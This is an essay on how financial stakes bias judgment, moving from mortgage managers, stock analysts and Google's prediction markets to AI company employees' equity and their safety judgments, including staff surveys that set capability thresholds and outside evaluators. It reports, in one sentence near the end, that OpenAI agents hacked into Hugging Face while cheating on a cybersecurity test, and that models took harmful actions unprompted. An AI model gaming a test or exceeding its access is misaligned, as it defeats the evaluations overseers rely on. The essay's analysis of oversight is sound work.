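The first two rows add up yearly rates. The managers did not sell early, and they bought more than the analysts or the lawyers. The difference from the analysts was clearly statistically significant in 2005, but the difference from the lawyers was not significant in any year of the boom. The safest conclusion is that the managers were no more cautious than people without their inside view of the market.

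The managers' bonuses might explain the buying. Among those who bought homes, the managers' average reported income was 37 percent higher in 2004–2006 than in the previous four years, while the analysts' was 16 percent higher. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected his bonuses to end, and so bought a cheaper house relative to his income. The managers' purchases averaged 3.2 times their income before the boom and 3.4 times during it. Many then sold these homes in 2007 and 2008, apparently often because they had lost their jobs.

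The comparison most relevant to bias is between the 161 managers whose firms issued the securities and the 239 whose firms invested in them. Trading in homes lowered returns by 7.2 points for managers at the issuing firms and by 1.6 for those at the investing firms. If the sellers had secretly known better than their customers, we would expect their returns to have fallen less. A sincere bias toward what they sold would explain the result, but optimists may also have been drawn to selling, or the sellers may have had bigger bonuses to spend.

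A manager's home purchase shows what he expected of house prices, but not what he thought of the loans he was selling. Lawsuits after the crash uncovered emails in which people who put these loan products together called them garbage. A manager could have known that many of the loans were bad and still sincerely expected prices to keep rising, while being dishonest about the product. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data provide little evidence about beliefs in the subprime market, where borrowers had poor credit. They also could not see the managers' other investments, so some may have bet against housing elsewhere, although this was difficult and expensive.

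Buying at the top also doesn't prove that a person reasoned badly, since a careful person with the same information might have missed the bubble too. An early draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), reports that real estate lawyers, who also knew the market well, did better with their own homes than the managers did. This hints that the information was good enough to spot the bubble. But these lawyers also profit from a busy housing market, so having less at stake may not explain the difference.

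### Analysts whose two opinions disagree

Stock analysts publish a recommendation, such as "buy" or "sell", and a forecast of the company's earnings. Their recommendations are too positive on average. Analysts may inflate them deliberately, to persuade small investors to buy and to please the company's managers, or they may sincerely be too optimistic. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, distinguished between these explanations by comparing each analyst's recommendations with their forecasts.

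Suppose most analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 a share. One analyst rates it a strong buy and forecasts $2.20. Her rating and forecast are both optimistic, so she probably believes them. Another also rates it a strong buy but forecasts $1.90. He praises the stock to ordinary investors but gives a less optimistic number to professionals, who pay more attention to forecasts.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this second pattern was common, and more so among analysts whose incentives conflicted more with investors' interests. The clearest case is affiliated analysts, whose employers also do investment banking for the company they cover. An earlier version of the paper (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) found that affiliated analysts' more optimistic recommendations went with less optimistic forecasts, while unaffiliated analysts' recommendations and forecasts rose and fell together.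 The same individuals also tended to repeat the pattern, which suggests it was a habit.

A single analyst who pairs a weak earnings forecast with a favorable recommendation proves little, because an analyst can honestly expect a bad quarter and still think the shares are cheap. But that would not explain why the mismatch is concentrated among analysts whose employers have business with the company, unless banks win business from companies whose shares are cheap despite weak earnings.

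It is less clear that the low forecast is the analyst's true opinion, because a company looks good when it beats a forecast, so a low number can also be a favor to its managers. Xing and Li (2019), in *The cost of speaking in two tongues*, found that analysts forecast less accurately when they used this strategy, which we would not expect if their forecasts were their honest best estimates. But the strategy made them more likely to keep their jobs or avoid a move to a smaller firm. The contradiction is therefore good evidence that affiliated analysts distort something deliberately, but it does not show exactly what they believe.

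Analysts who are optimistic in both their recommendations and their earnings forecasts fit the description of sincere bias, but their financial stake may not have caused it. Malmendier and Shanthikumar attribute such optimism to credulity or self-selection, which would include analysts choosing to cover companies they already like.

### Bets on one's own company

Google let its employees bet on the company's goals. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied these bets and similar ones at Ford and a basic materials conglomerate. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if an event happens. If a contract pays 100 points when a project finishes on time and trades at 70, the traders as a group put the chance of finishing on time at roughly 70 percent.

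Google opened its prediction markets to all employees, and 1,465 of them traded between 2005 and 2007. They used play money that the company converted into raffle tickets for prizes worth about $25 to $100 per active trader each quarter. The raffle rewarded accuracy, because an employee who bought an overpriced contract out of enthusiasm could expect to lose tickets.

The employees were too optimistic anyway. The table, from the 2013 working paper, shows how far the price of a contract on the best outcome for Google exceeded its payout.

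| Subject of the market | Excess price of the best outcome (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| All subjects that could be good or bad for Google | 10 |
| Finishing projects on time | 24 |
| Quality of Google's products | 9 (could be chance) |
| Demand for Google's products | 4 (could be chance) |
| Outside events | −11 |

Contracts on projects finishing on time that traded at 50 paid about 25 on average. The bias was largest for the outcomes that employees controlled most directly, and it reversed for outside events, about which traders were too pessimistic. At the third firm, 57 selected employees bet mostly on commodity prices, economic statistics and politics. They showed no consistent optimism, so the bias at Google does not seem to come from prediction markets themselves.

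Ford's results are harder to interpret. Its employees bet on whether focus groups would like new car features, and the contracts traded about 11 points too high. But at Ford, betting on success always meant buying a contract, so a preference for buying over selling would produce the same result. The 2013 paper reported an optimism bias at both Google and Ford, but the summary of the published article mentions only Google.

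At Google, newer employees and friends of people working on the project in question made more optimistic trades. The project's own staff also leaned toward optimism, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. Some of the newer employees' optimism may have been ignorance. Google advised its teams to set goals they would meet only 65 percent of the time, and most new employees came straight from university and may have mistaken a goal for a forecast.

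Employees may also have bet on their own projects to impress their bosses, which would be strategic distortion. But one finding suggests this isn't the full explanation. When Google's shares rose by 2 percent, traders overpriced good outcomes by an extra 3 to 4 points the next day, and the effect was gone the day after that. Cowgill and Zitzewitz attribute this to a company-wide change of mood. An employee trying to impress his boss would have no particular reason to try harder after a good day on the stock market. Gains on their shares may have lifted employees' mood, but so may pride in the company, and the data can't separate the two.

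The markets were accurate despite the bias. The working paper compares their average squared error, which gives large mistakes extra weight, with that of the companies' own experts. At Ford, the markets' error in predicting weekly sales was about a quarter lower than that of the professional forecasters, although the sample was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = .10). At Google, the error in predicting demand was 27 percent lower than that of the managers who had helped define the contracts, and at the third firm it was 8 to 9 percent lower. Some of these experts may not have tried very hard. Still, a biased group can outperform a well-informed individual because many of its members' errors cancel out. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the record of company markets as mixed.

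Despite the bias, employees still bet against their bosses. Google had failed for six straight quarters to hire an executive for an important project, and employees betting in the markets had predicted each failure. At a company meeting, a senior manager joked that he was outraged by "the lack of brown-nosing at this company". He said that management had changed its plans in response, and the company made the hire the next quarter.

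### Keeping quiet

Unlike Google's traders, most employees never have to express an opinion about their employer, and a financial stake can affect whether they do. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options (rights to buy shares later at a fixed price) in years when they were misreporting their finances than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. The misreporting companies that granted more options were also more likely to avoid whistle-blowing allegations. Fortune (2017) puts the increase in options at 14 percent, based on 663 companies that faced lawsuits over misreporting between 1996 and 2011.

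When a fraud is exposed, stock options lose a larger percentage of their value than shares do. Suppose an employee has options to buy 5,000 shares at $20 each and the price is $50. If reporting the fraud would halve the price to $25, the value of her options would fall from $150,000 to $25,000. That is a loss of five sixths, compared with half for a shareholder. If she can't exercise the options for another two years, she would have to wait that long to take her profit before reporting the fraud.

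This does not establish that companies grant options to keep employees quiet, or that employees stay quiet because of them. Sloan (2016), in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, calls the evidence "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". A company with an inflated share price may find options a cheap way to pay people, even if it has no plan to keep them quiet. The sample also includes only companies that someone eventually accused, so it omits any fraud that stayed hidden because nobody spoke up. And options may lead employees to take part in misconduct as well as to ignore it. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that when ordinary employees received more options, companies did more to manage their reported earnings through real business decisions, such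 as the timing of spending. The link was weaker where monitoring was stricter.

Even if options do reduce whistle-blowing, they may not change what employees believe. An employee who thinks the accounts are false but says nothing is not sincerely biased, and strictly she has not made a distorted statement either. She may want to protect her options, but she may also fear losing her job or feel loyal to her colleagues. Another employee's options may have led her to believe a flattering explanation for the numbers, so she sees nothing to report. Call and colleagues can observe only the number of whistle-blowers, so they cannot tell these two cases apart.

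Asking employees for a private judgment, with a reward for accuracy, could distinguish those who see a problem but keep quiet from those who see nothing wrong. The financial rewards that the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistle-blowers may persuade the first group to speak up but mean little to the second.

Silence can mislead outsiders even when everyone who speaks is honest and unbiased. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 employees think the accounts are sound and 40 doubt it. If a journalist calls and all 60 say what they think, but only ten of the doubters do, 86 percent of the opinions the journalist hears will be favorable. The employees who trust the accounts also hear fewer doubts from colleagues than they would if everyone spoke, so they may go on sincerely believing the accounts are sound when they aren't. Doubters who stay silent may in time persuade themselves that there was never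 much to report.

### Real stakes, inside knowledge and feedback

The mortgage managers were no more cautious than the lawyers, even though they were spending more than three times their annual income on each home, which gave them a much stronger reason to be accurate than any bonus a researcher could offer. This weakens the common objection that people in laboratory experiments would think more carefully if their own money were at risk.

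In Google's prediction markets, people working on a project and their friends made about a tenth of the trades on that project, but they did not make a reliable profit. Software engineers as a whole did. They had the expertise to judge a project, and most had no personal connection to the one they were betting on. The project's staff may have known more but been too hopeful to profit from it, although the estimates are not precise enough to show this.

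Repeated feedback is the most promising of the three. When Google's markets began, contracts on the best outcomes were overpriced by about 21 points, and by the end of the two and a half years the bias had disappeared. The traders who had made the most money tended to bet against optimism and were more likely to keep trading. The number of trades a person had already made had no clear relation to how optimistic her bets were. This suggests that the market improved partly because optimists gave up or lost influence over the price, not because they changed their minds. Longer-serving employees were less optimistic, which suggests some learning, unless the most optimistic employees had left the company.

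Feedback can also strengthen a mistake. The mortgage managers saw house prices rise year after year until 2006, and each rise seemed to confirm that they had been right to buy. By contrast, overconfident traders betting on Google projects soon learned they were wrong, because they could see at the end of the quarter whether a project was finished.

Companies do not always want feedback from prediction markets. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers shut down or restricted a market after it forecast problems with a project, and one of those projects became a well-known failure. Google ran no markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue, because employees might have gained inside information from them. Its employees therefore got no market feedback on the questions where their shares gave them the most to gain from optimism.

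## AI company employees: what they stand to gain and what they have said about safety

Like Google's traders, employees of AI companies judge their employer's work while owning part of it. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, because it had to publish them before listing its shares. It sold its first public shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and trading began on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

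### Shares, options and when staff can sell

Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held equity worth a combined $232 billion on the first day of trading, an average of about $44 million each (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). If that total includes the seven founders, whose shares are together worth about $140 billion, the average for everyone else is closer to $17 million.

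Neither average describes a typical employee. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports from the company's filing that it had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, so at least four in five joined after that. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* reports that the share price rose from $5.61 in March 2025 to $25.91 in February 2026 and about $71 in September 2026, adjusted for a later share split. At $83 a share, an employee who received $500,000 of shares at the March 2025 price would hold about $7.4 million, while one who received the same amount at the September 2026 price would hold about $580,000.

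Employees would lose much of this equity if they left the company, because they earn it in stages, a process called vesting, and forfeit whatever has not vested when they leave. On June 30, 2026, staff stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and $50.1 billion of that had vested. Staff also hold restricted stock units, which become shares when they vest.

Anthropic's options cost an average of only $2.89 a share to exercise, unlike the whistle-blower's options in the earlier example. If the share price fell from $83 to $41.50, the options would lose 52 percent of their value, compared with 50 percent for the shares. So options give a typical holder at Anthropic little more reason to fear bad news than shares would. The newest employees have the least to lose in dollars, though not necessarily as a proportion of their wealth.

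Anthropic's staff cannot sell all their shares at once. According to IBTimes UK, eligible employees could sell up to 10 percent of the holdings covered by the restrictions from the first trading day and may sell another 35 percent after the company publishes its 2026 results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that most will then need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. US rules require 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. So an employee who discovers a serious safety problem this winter can't sell most of her shares before the public hears of it.

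These rules also make share sales a poor guide to what staff believe. In April 2026, current and former employees and other holders sold shares worth $4.66 billion at $25.91 each. Protos names the chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the sellers. The price has since more than tripled, so the sales look like ordinary prudence by people whose wealth was nearly all in one company. The founders' sales when Anthropic listed also look like prudence. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, exactly one-seventh of the number that existing holders sold in the offering. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million, between 1 and 2 percent of an average founder's holding.

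OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has not gone public yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says it is now expected to list in 2027. But its current and former employees already sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Less is known publicly about how much its employees own, because it has not had to publish a prospectus.

### Giving the money away

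Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The pledge is voluntary and revocable (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Employees can also make pledges, and the company donates three shares for every share given by longer-serving staff and one for every share given by people who received job offers on or after May 17, 2024. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching donations could come to about $53 billion.

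Employees have already donated some of their shares. Protos reports that Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense to match shares that employees donated in August 2026, and later settled it with about 28 million of its own shares. Since Anthropic matched each donated share with one to three of its own, employees must have given between 9 and 28 million shares.

A pledge reduces what an employee can gain personally, but it doesn't make her indifferent to the share price. If she pledges 1,000 shares and the company adds 3,000, her chosen charities receive $332,000 at a price of $83 a share and half that at $41.50. If she cares about those charities, she still wants the price to be high, and she can see that wish as unselfish. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to organizations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find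 the most effective ways of doing good. A donor could sincerely reason that Anthropic's success makes AI safer because it pays for safety research, and she may be right, but that conclusion is also convenient for someone with shares.

The pledges also give employees some power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, describes a special class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares carry votes on a few matters and no right to profits. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the filing to mean that employees receive them almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. On that reading, the employees with the most say are those who have pledged the most, though the votes don't show how much equity they are keeping.

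### OpenAI's exit terms in 2024

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, could lose equity that had already vested.

Vested equity is ordinarily pay for work already done, so the terms made departing employees choose between money they had already earned and the freedom to criticize the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. He said that his equity, worth about $1.7 million, made up the great majority of his family's wealth. Most people facing that choice would presumably sign, so outsiders would hear less criticism from former employees than those employees had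 to offer.

Within days of the report, OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and released former employees from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so. The following month, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking companies not to enforce such agreements over risk-related concerns and to let staff raise those concerns anonymously.

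The old terms clearly gave former employees a financial reason to stay silent, but they aren't evidence about whether equity changes what people think. A former employee who signed could remain as worried as Kokotajlo was. The replacement terms removed a penalty for speaking, but a former employee with shares still loses money if her criticism lowers their price.

### Surveys that decide whether a model is dangerous

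Anthropic asks some employees for a judgment that can affect how it releases a model. Its safety policy requires stronger safeguards for models with certain abilities. One of these was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that could do this might speed up AI research so much that people couldn't supervise it.

For earlier models, the company relied mainly on tests of programming and research tasks. As models began to pass most of these tests, it relied more on asking staff. The results appear in system cards, the reports AI companies publish about a new model's abilities and risks.

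| Model | Staff asked | What they judged | Said yes | Estimated gain in their own productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 | Whether it could fully automate a junior researcher's work | 0 | 15% to 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 18 | Whether it could fully automate an entry-level remote researcher's work | 0 | Median 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 16 | Whether, with better tools, it could replace an entry-level researcher within three months | 0, after follow-up | 30% to 700%, median 100% |

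Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* presented the survey alongside test results, but in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the survey was the main evidence. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic rests its judgment of the model's ability, and therefore of its risk, primarily on what the 16 respondents said.

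At first, only 11 of the 16 clearly ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. Anthropic went back to the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher, who saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey, though he did not expect the model to be dangerous.

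Following up only with people who gave a particular answer can bias a survey even if every respondent is honest. Suppose 20 of 100 employees misread the question, with ten saying yes when they mean no and ten saying no when they mean yes. If the company goes back only to those who said yes, it corrects the first ten but misses the other ten, so it undercounts the people who think the model has crossed the threshold. The employees also learn which answer surprised their employer. A fairer procedure would ask the same follow-up questions of everyone, or of a random selection from both sides.

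The sample is small as well. Even if all 16 answers were independent and accurate reports of opinion, zero out of 16 is compatible with up to 17 percent of similar employees believing that the model had crossed the threshold. More seriously, the opinions are probably not independent, because these people work with the same tools and talk to one another. Asking 100 of them would reduce chance error but not an error that they all share.

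A financial stake could push the answers either way. Saying that a model falls short of the threshold spares the company the cost and delay of stronger safeguards, but employees also profit when investors think the models are powerful. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude wrote 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026 and that its engineers contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Those claims don't contradict the survey, which came seven months earlier and asked about a researcher's whole job. Still, an enthusiastic employee has reason to call the model transformative when talking to investors and limited when asked about the threshold, much like an analyst who issues a glowing recommendation with a modest forecast.

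The productivity estimates leave a lot of room for bias of either kind. When one person thinks a model makes her 30 percent more productive and another says 700 percent, they may have different jobs, or they may be guessing. Nobody appears to have checked the estimates against measured output or paid anyone for accuracy, so we can't tell from the cards whether a biased answer is sincere or is meant to be useful to the employer.

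Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under its existing safeguards, but he wrote in the second part of *Claude Opus 4.6* that the process for making such decisions was breaking down and could not be relied on for the next generation of models.

### Ratings by the company and its own models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports that the company had judged its more capable model, Claude Fable 5, to pose "very low alignment risk", meaning risk of harm from a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend. It adds that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties of this kind. These are the company's judgments, and the people who contributed to them had a stake in the release.

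In September 2026 Anthropic published another measure, the share of its own AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic disclosed that it had used its own models to make the ratings. The models own no shares, so they have no financial stake, but their ratings may still be biased because Anthropic's training may have made them generous or harsh about work done by Claude. Outside researchers could test this by rating a random sample of the same projects without seeing the models' ratings.

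Here too, it is unclear which way the financial stake would bias judgment. A high figure would worry anyone who fears that AI will improve itself faster than people can control it, but it may be good news to a shareholder. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as making this kind of self-improvement the core of the business plan and claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

The prospectus is also a statement about safety, but the company has a different incentive in writing it. A company that hides a known risk from investors can be sued, so it has reason to list every danger it can. The first of Anthropic's 88 risk factors, quoted by Mint, is that its models have already acted in unintended ways, including taking harmful actions without being told to, and may do so again. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the document, which mentions a threat to humanity's existence only briefly,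 plays down the danger. The prospectus could list many risks and still play down this one. The law encourages companies to disclose what might hurt shareholders, which gives them less reason to dwell on an outcome in which everyone dies and shares have no value.

### Speaking against the stake

Some employees have said things that seem to go against their interests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter in support of slowing the development of the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. That so many employees signed may be evidence that owning shares doesn't simply make people believe whatever raises the share price.

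However, how much an employee stands to lose from a slowdown depends on which companies slow down. Suppose her shares will be worth $1 million if every company races ahead. If only her own company slows, its rivals take its customers and her shares fall to $400,000. If every company slows, hers keeps its place and her shares are worth $900,000. Signing a call for every company to slow therefore shows at most that she would accept a loss of $100,000, not $600,000. She might even gain, because a common limit could spare the companies some of their enormous spending on computers and make it harder for newcomers to catch up. Her shares might then be worth $1.1 million.

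These figures are invented, and the real effect could go the other way. Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion presumably assumes rapid growth, and a long slowdown could reduce it far more than my example allows. Signers who expected that were accepting a serious financial risk. But we can't tell from a signature what the signer expected, and two employers' endorsement made signing safer for their staff than criticism usually is.

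Anthropic's own position is similar. Mowshowitz reports that the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. A reasonable argument for this is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. Both biased and unbiased employees could find that argument convincing, so support for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether an employee is biased. Support for slowing one's own company first would be better evidence of unbiased judgment.

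The number of signers is also hard to interpret. Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees, so even if every signer worked there, they would be only about a fifth of its staff. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, worried about their careers, or never read the letter.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months and so gave up his equity, none of which vests before six months. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic.

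That is good evidence that he meant what he said, since leaving two months later would have paid him more. It is weaker evidence that he is right. He still owns equity in OpenAI, so he kept a stake in the industry. But he criticized OpenAI equally, so what he said could only hurt that equity if anyone acted on it. The exception is if people had blamed only Anthropic, which might have helped its rival. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. His complaint was about what the pressure to race would lead to, so his resignation was not testimony about the company's past conduct. He suggested to other researchers that a temporary pause might be necessary, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

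One person's resignation can't show how equity affects the colleagues who stay. People who are more worried are more likely to leave, so the average opinion among those who remain would become more favorable even if no one changed their mind. He had also worked there only a short time, so leaving cost him less than it would have cost someone with years of vested and unvested shares. We don't know how many people who shared his views stayed for the money, or because they thought they could do more good inside the company.

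One colleague who stayed agreed with much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This is compatible with the company's "very low" rating for Fable 5, because that rating concerned one existing model and Hubinger was talking about much more capable systems that nobody has built.

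Hubinger's belief that AI could kill everyone doesn't clearly run against his stake, because it implies that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, which an investor may find attractive. His admission that his employer has no plan does run against it, because it criticizes work he is responsible for. This suggests that employment and equity don't prevent a person from reaching an unwelcome conclusion, at least about the future. But Hubinger also said the company was doing its best, and his job, his colleagues and any shares he holds would all push him toward that judgment. Coxon, looking at the same company, said it was not acting responsibly. He described an "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that could help people justify pressing ahead.

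## How far the experiments apply to AI company employees

No published study appears to have tested whether AI company employees judge their own employer's safety record more favorably than outsiders do. The closest research compares either AI researchers by type of employer or named employers on another subject.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed people who publish AI research. Respondents in industry and in universities gave the same median probability, 5 percent, that AI will cause human extinction. Industry respondents gave a slightly higher median probability that the overall outcome of very advanced AI would be extremely good (12.75 percent, compared with 10 percent among academics), but both groups gave the same medians for bad outcomes. This is weak evidence about AI company employees, because "industry" covers every kind of company that employs AI researchers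 and the questions were about AI in general rather than respondents' employers. Many people also answer such questions with a round number like 5 percent, so two groups can have the same median even if their views differ.

Other surveys reach few of the relevant people. Only nine of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they worked for a frontier AI company, one that builds the most capable models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) groups its 111 respondents into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, but not by employer. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) compares named employers, including Google DeepMind (67 respondents) and Apple (30), and found no significant differences between them, but its questions were about how workplaces treat people.

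The interviews in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) are more directly relevant. Every participant from a frontier company had thought seriously about AI that automates AI research, while academics often had not. One company employee was impressed by how openly the company's leaders discussed the dangers. That impression could be accurate, or it could reflect loyalty to the company. Several academics described a culture that rewards skepticism, so they are not a neutral standard for measuring the employees' bias.

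### Employees and experimental subjects compared

Without a direct test of AI company employees, we have to judge how closely they resemble the people in the experiments. The table's fourth column gives the likely effect of each difference on sincere bias.

| Feature | In most experiments | For AI company employees | Effect on bias | Results that bear on this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the stake | A few dollars | Can be most of a person's wealth | Probably stronger, by an unknown amount | Mortgage managers bought homes near the peak, but a loss fifty times larger barely increased wishful thinking |
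| Duration of the stake | Minutes or hours | Years | Unclear | The theory of moral seduction predicts a growing bias, but longer-serving Google employees were less optimistic |
| Ambiguity of the evidence | One file, chart or pattern | No agreed standard for adequate safeguards | Stronger | Forensic experts favored their side more on the test that left more to their judgment |
| Role | Assigned shortly before the task | A chosen employer and daily colleagues | Stronger, except perhaps for staff whose job is to find faults | Agents on a flat fee favored their side |
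| Feedback | Little or none | Fast for small incidents, none for catastrophes | Weaker for small incidents, stronger for catastrophes | Optimism in Google's markets disappeared over two and a half years of settled bets |
| Expertise | Usually students | Often specialists | Little change | Experience made no difference among auditors, and trained forensic clinicians were biased too |
| Accountability to an audience | A client or the experimenter | Managers, colleagues, investors and sometimes the public | Depends on what the audience wants | Agents leaned toward their clients, while student auditors grew more suspicious when their group would see their losses |

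The evidence is strongest for ambiguity and role. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. An OpenAI employee can more easily persuade herself that any careful testing program would have accidents like this, or that the company responded well, than that the hack never happened. So we should expect employees and outsiders to agree more about what happened than about whether it reflects badly on the company.

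The timing also makes employees likely to be biased, because they know about their shares before they see most of the evidence, as did the advisers and litigants whose stakes affected their beliefs. Many employees may also think of their shares as money they already have. If so, they resemble the participants Engelmann and colleagues threatened with losses, who were more prone to wishful thinking than those who stood only to gain. But this is a guess, and a recent hire whose shares have not vested may think of them as a possible gain.

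Some roles could push in the opposite direction. Auditors hired by an investor were stricter than those hired by the company. An employee who tests models for dangerous behavior may similarly lean toward finding it, because finding it shows that her work matters. A survey that pools safety testers with product engineers could show no average bias even if the two groups are biased in opposite directions.

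We can't add up the rows of the table to predict the size of the bias, because the experiments measured their effects on different scales and hardly any of them varied two features at once. An employee's shares and her membership of the company also usually come together, so even a precise measurement of her bias would not show which had caused it. The cause matters for policy because making safety staff sell their shares would remove much of their financial stake but leave them members of the company.

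### What an employee's approval is worth

A biased opinion can still be informative. Suppose that 80 percent of a company's employees would approve of its safety record if the record were sound, and 40 percent would approve if it were unsound. Approval is then twice as likely if the record is sound, so someone who initially gave a sound record a 50 percent chance should raise that to 67 percent after hearing one employee approve. Disapproval is three times as likely if the record is unsound, because 60 percent would disapprove of an unsound record and only 20 percent of a sound one.

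The table shows the result of adding an 8-percentage-point bias toward approval, equal to the gap in approval rates between auditors working for the company and those working for an investor. It also shows three other ways approval could become too common.

| | Approve a sound record | Approve an unsound record | Approval favors "sound" by | Disapproval favors "unsound" by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
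| No tilt | 80% | 40% | 2.00 to 1 | 3.00 to 1 |
| 8-point tilt on every record | 88% | 48% | 1.83 to 1 | 4.33 to 1 |
| 8-point tilt on unsound records only | 80% | 48% | 1.67 to 1 | 2.60 to 1 |
| No tilt, but three in four doubters keep quiet | 94% of those who speak | 73% of those who speak | 1.29 to 1 | 4.64 to 1 |
| Nearly everyone approves | 96% | 88% | 1.09 to 1 | 3.00 to 1 |

An 8-point tilt makes approval only slightly weaker evidence that a record is sound. The probability of a sound record after one approval falls from 67 to 65 percent. If the tilt applies to every record, disapproval becomes stronger evidence that a record is unsound, because an employee who disapproves has overcome a bias toward approving. But if people look for excuses only for unsound records, disapproval becomes weaker evidence, because some employees who would rightly have disapproved no longer do.

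Silence does more harm than the tilt in this example. If 96 percent of staff would approve of a sound record and 88 percent of an unsound one, an approval is almost no evidence that the record is sound. Ten independent approvals would favor "sound" by only 2.4 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 at the original rates. But colleagues' opinions are rarely independent, so ten approvals might be little better evidence than one.

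So learning how often employees disapprove of anything is more useful than estimating their average bias. We can't tell which row of the table applies from the staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which all 16 respondents eventually gave the same answer. A company would make its favorable results more credible by publishing the results of many such surveys, including some in which staff said a model or safeguard had failed.

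### Who chooses and pays the outside evaluator

Outsiders could give more reliable judgments if they lost nothing by disapproving. The Gujarat reform achieved this by no longer letting factories choose and pay their auditors, and by having engineers repeat some of the readings. None of the new checks on AI companies includes all of these changes, although some have stopped the companies from paying the outsiders.

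In September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Tom's Guide notes that the two already had a joint business group. More than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking for evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with the companies they evaluate. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's own criteria rule out financial dependence. Accenture could survive losing Anthropic as a client, but the people who manage the account may have more to lose, as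 in the audit firms. Anthropic has said that in the long term the funding for evaluations should come from pooled or government sources.

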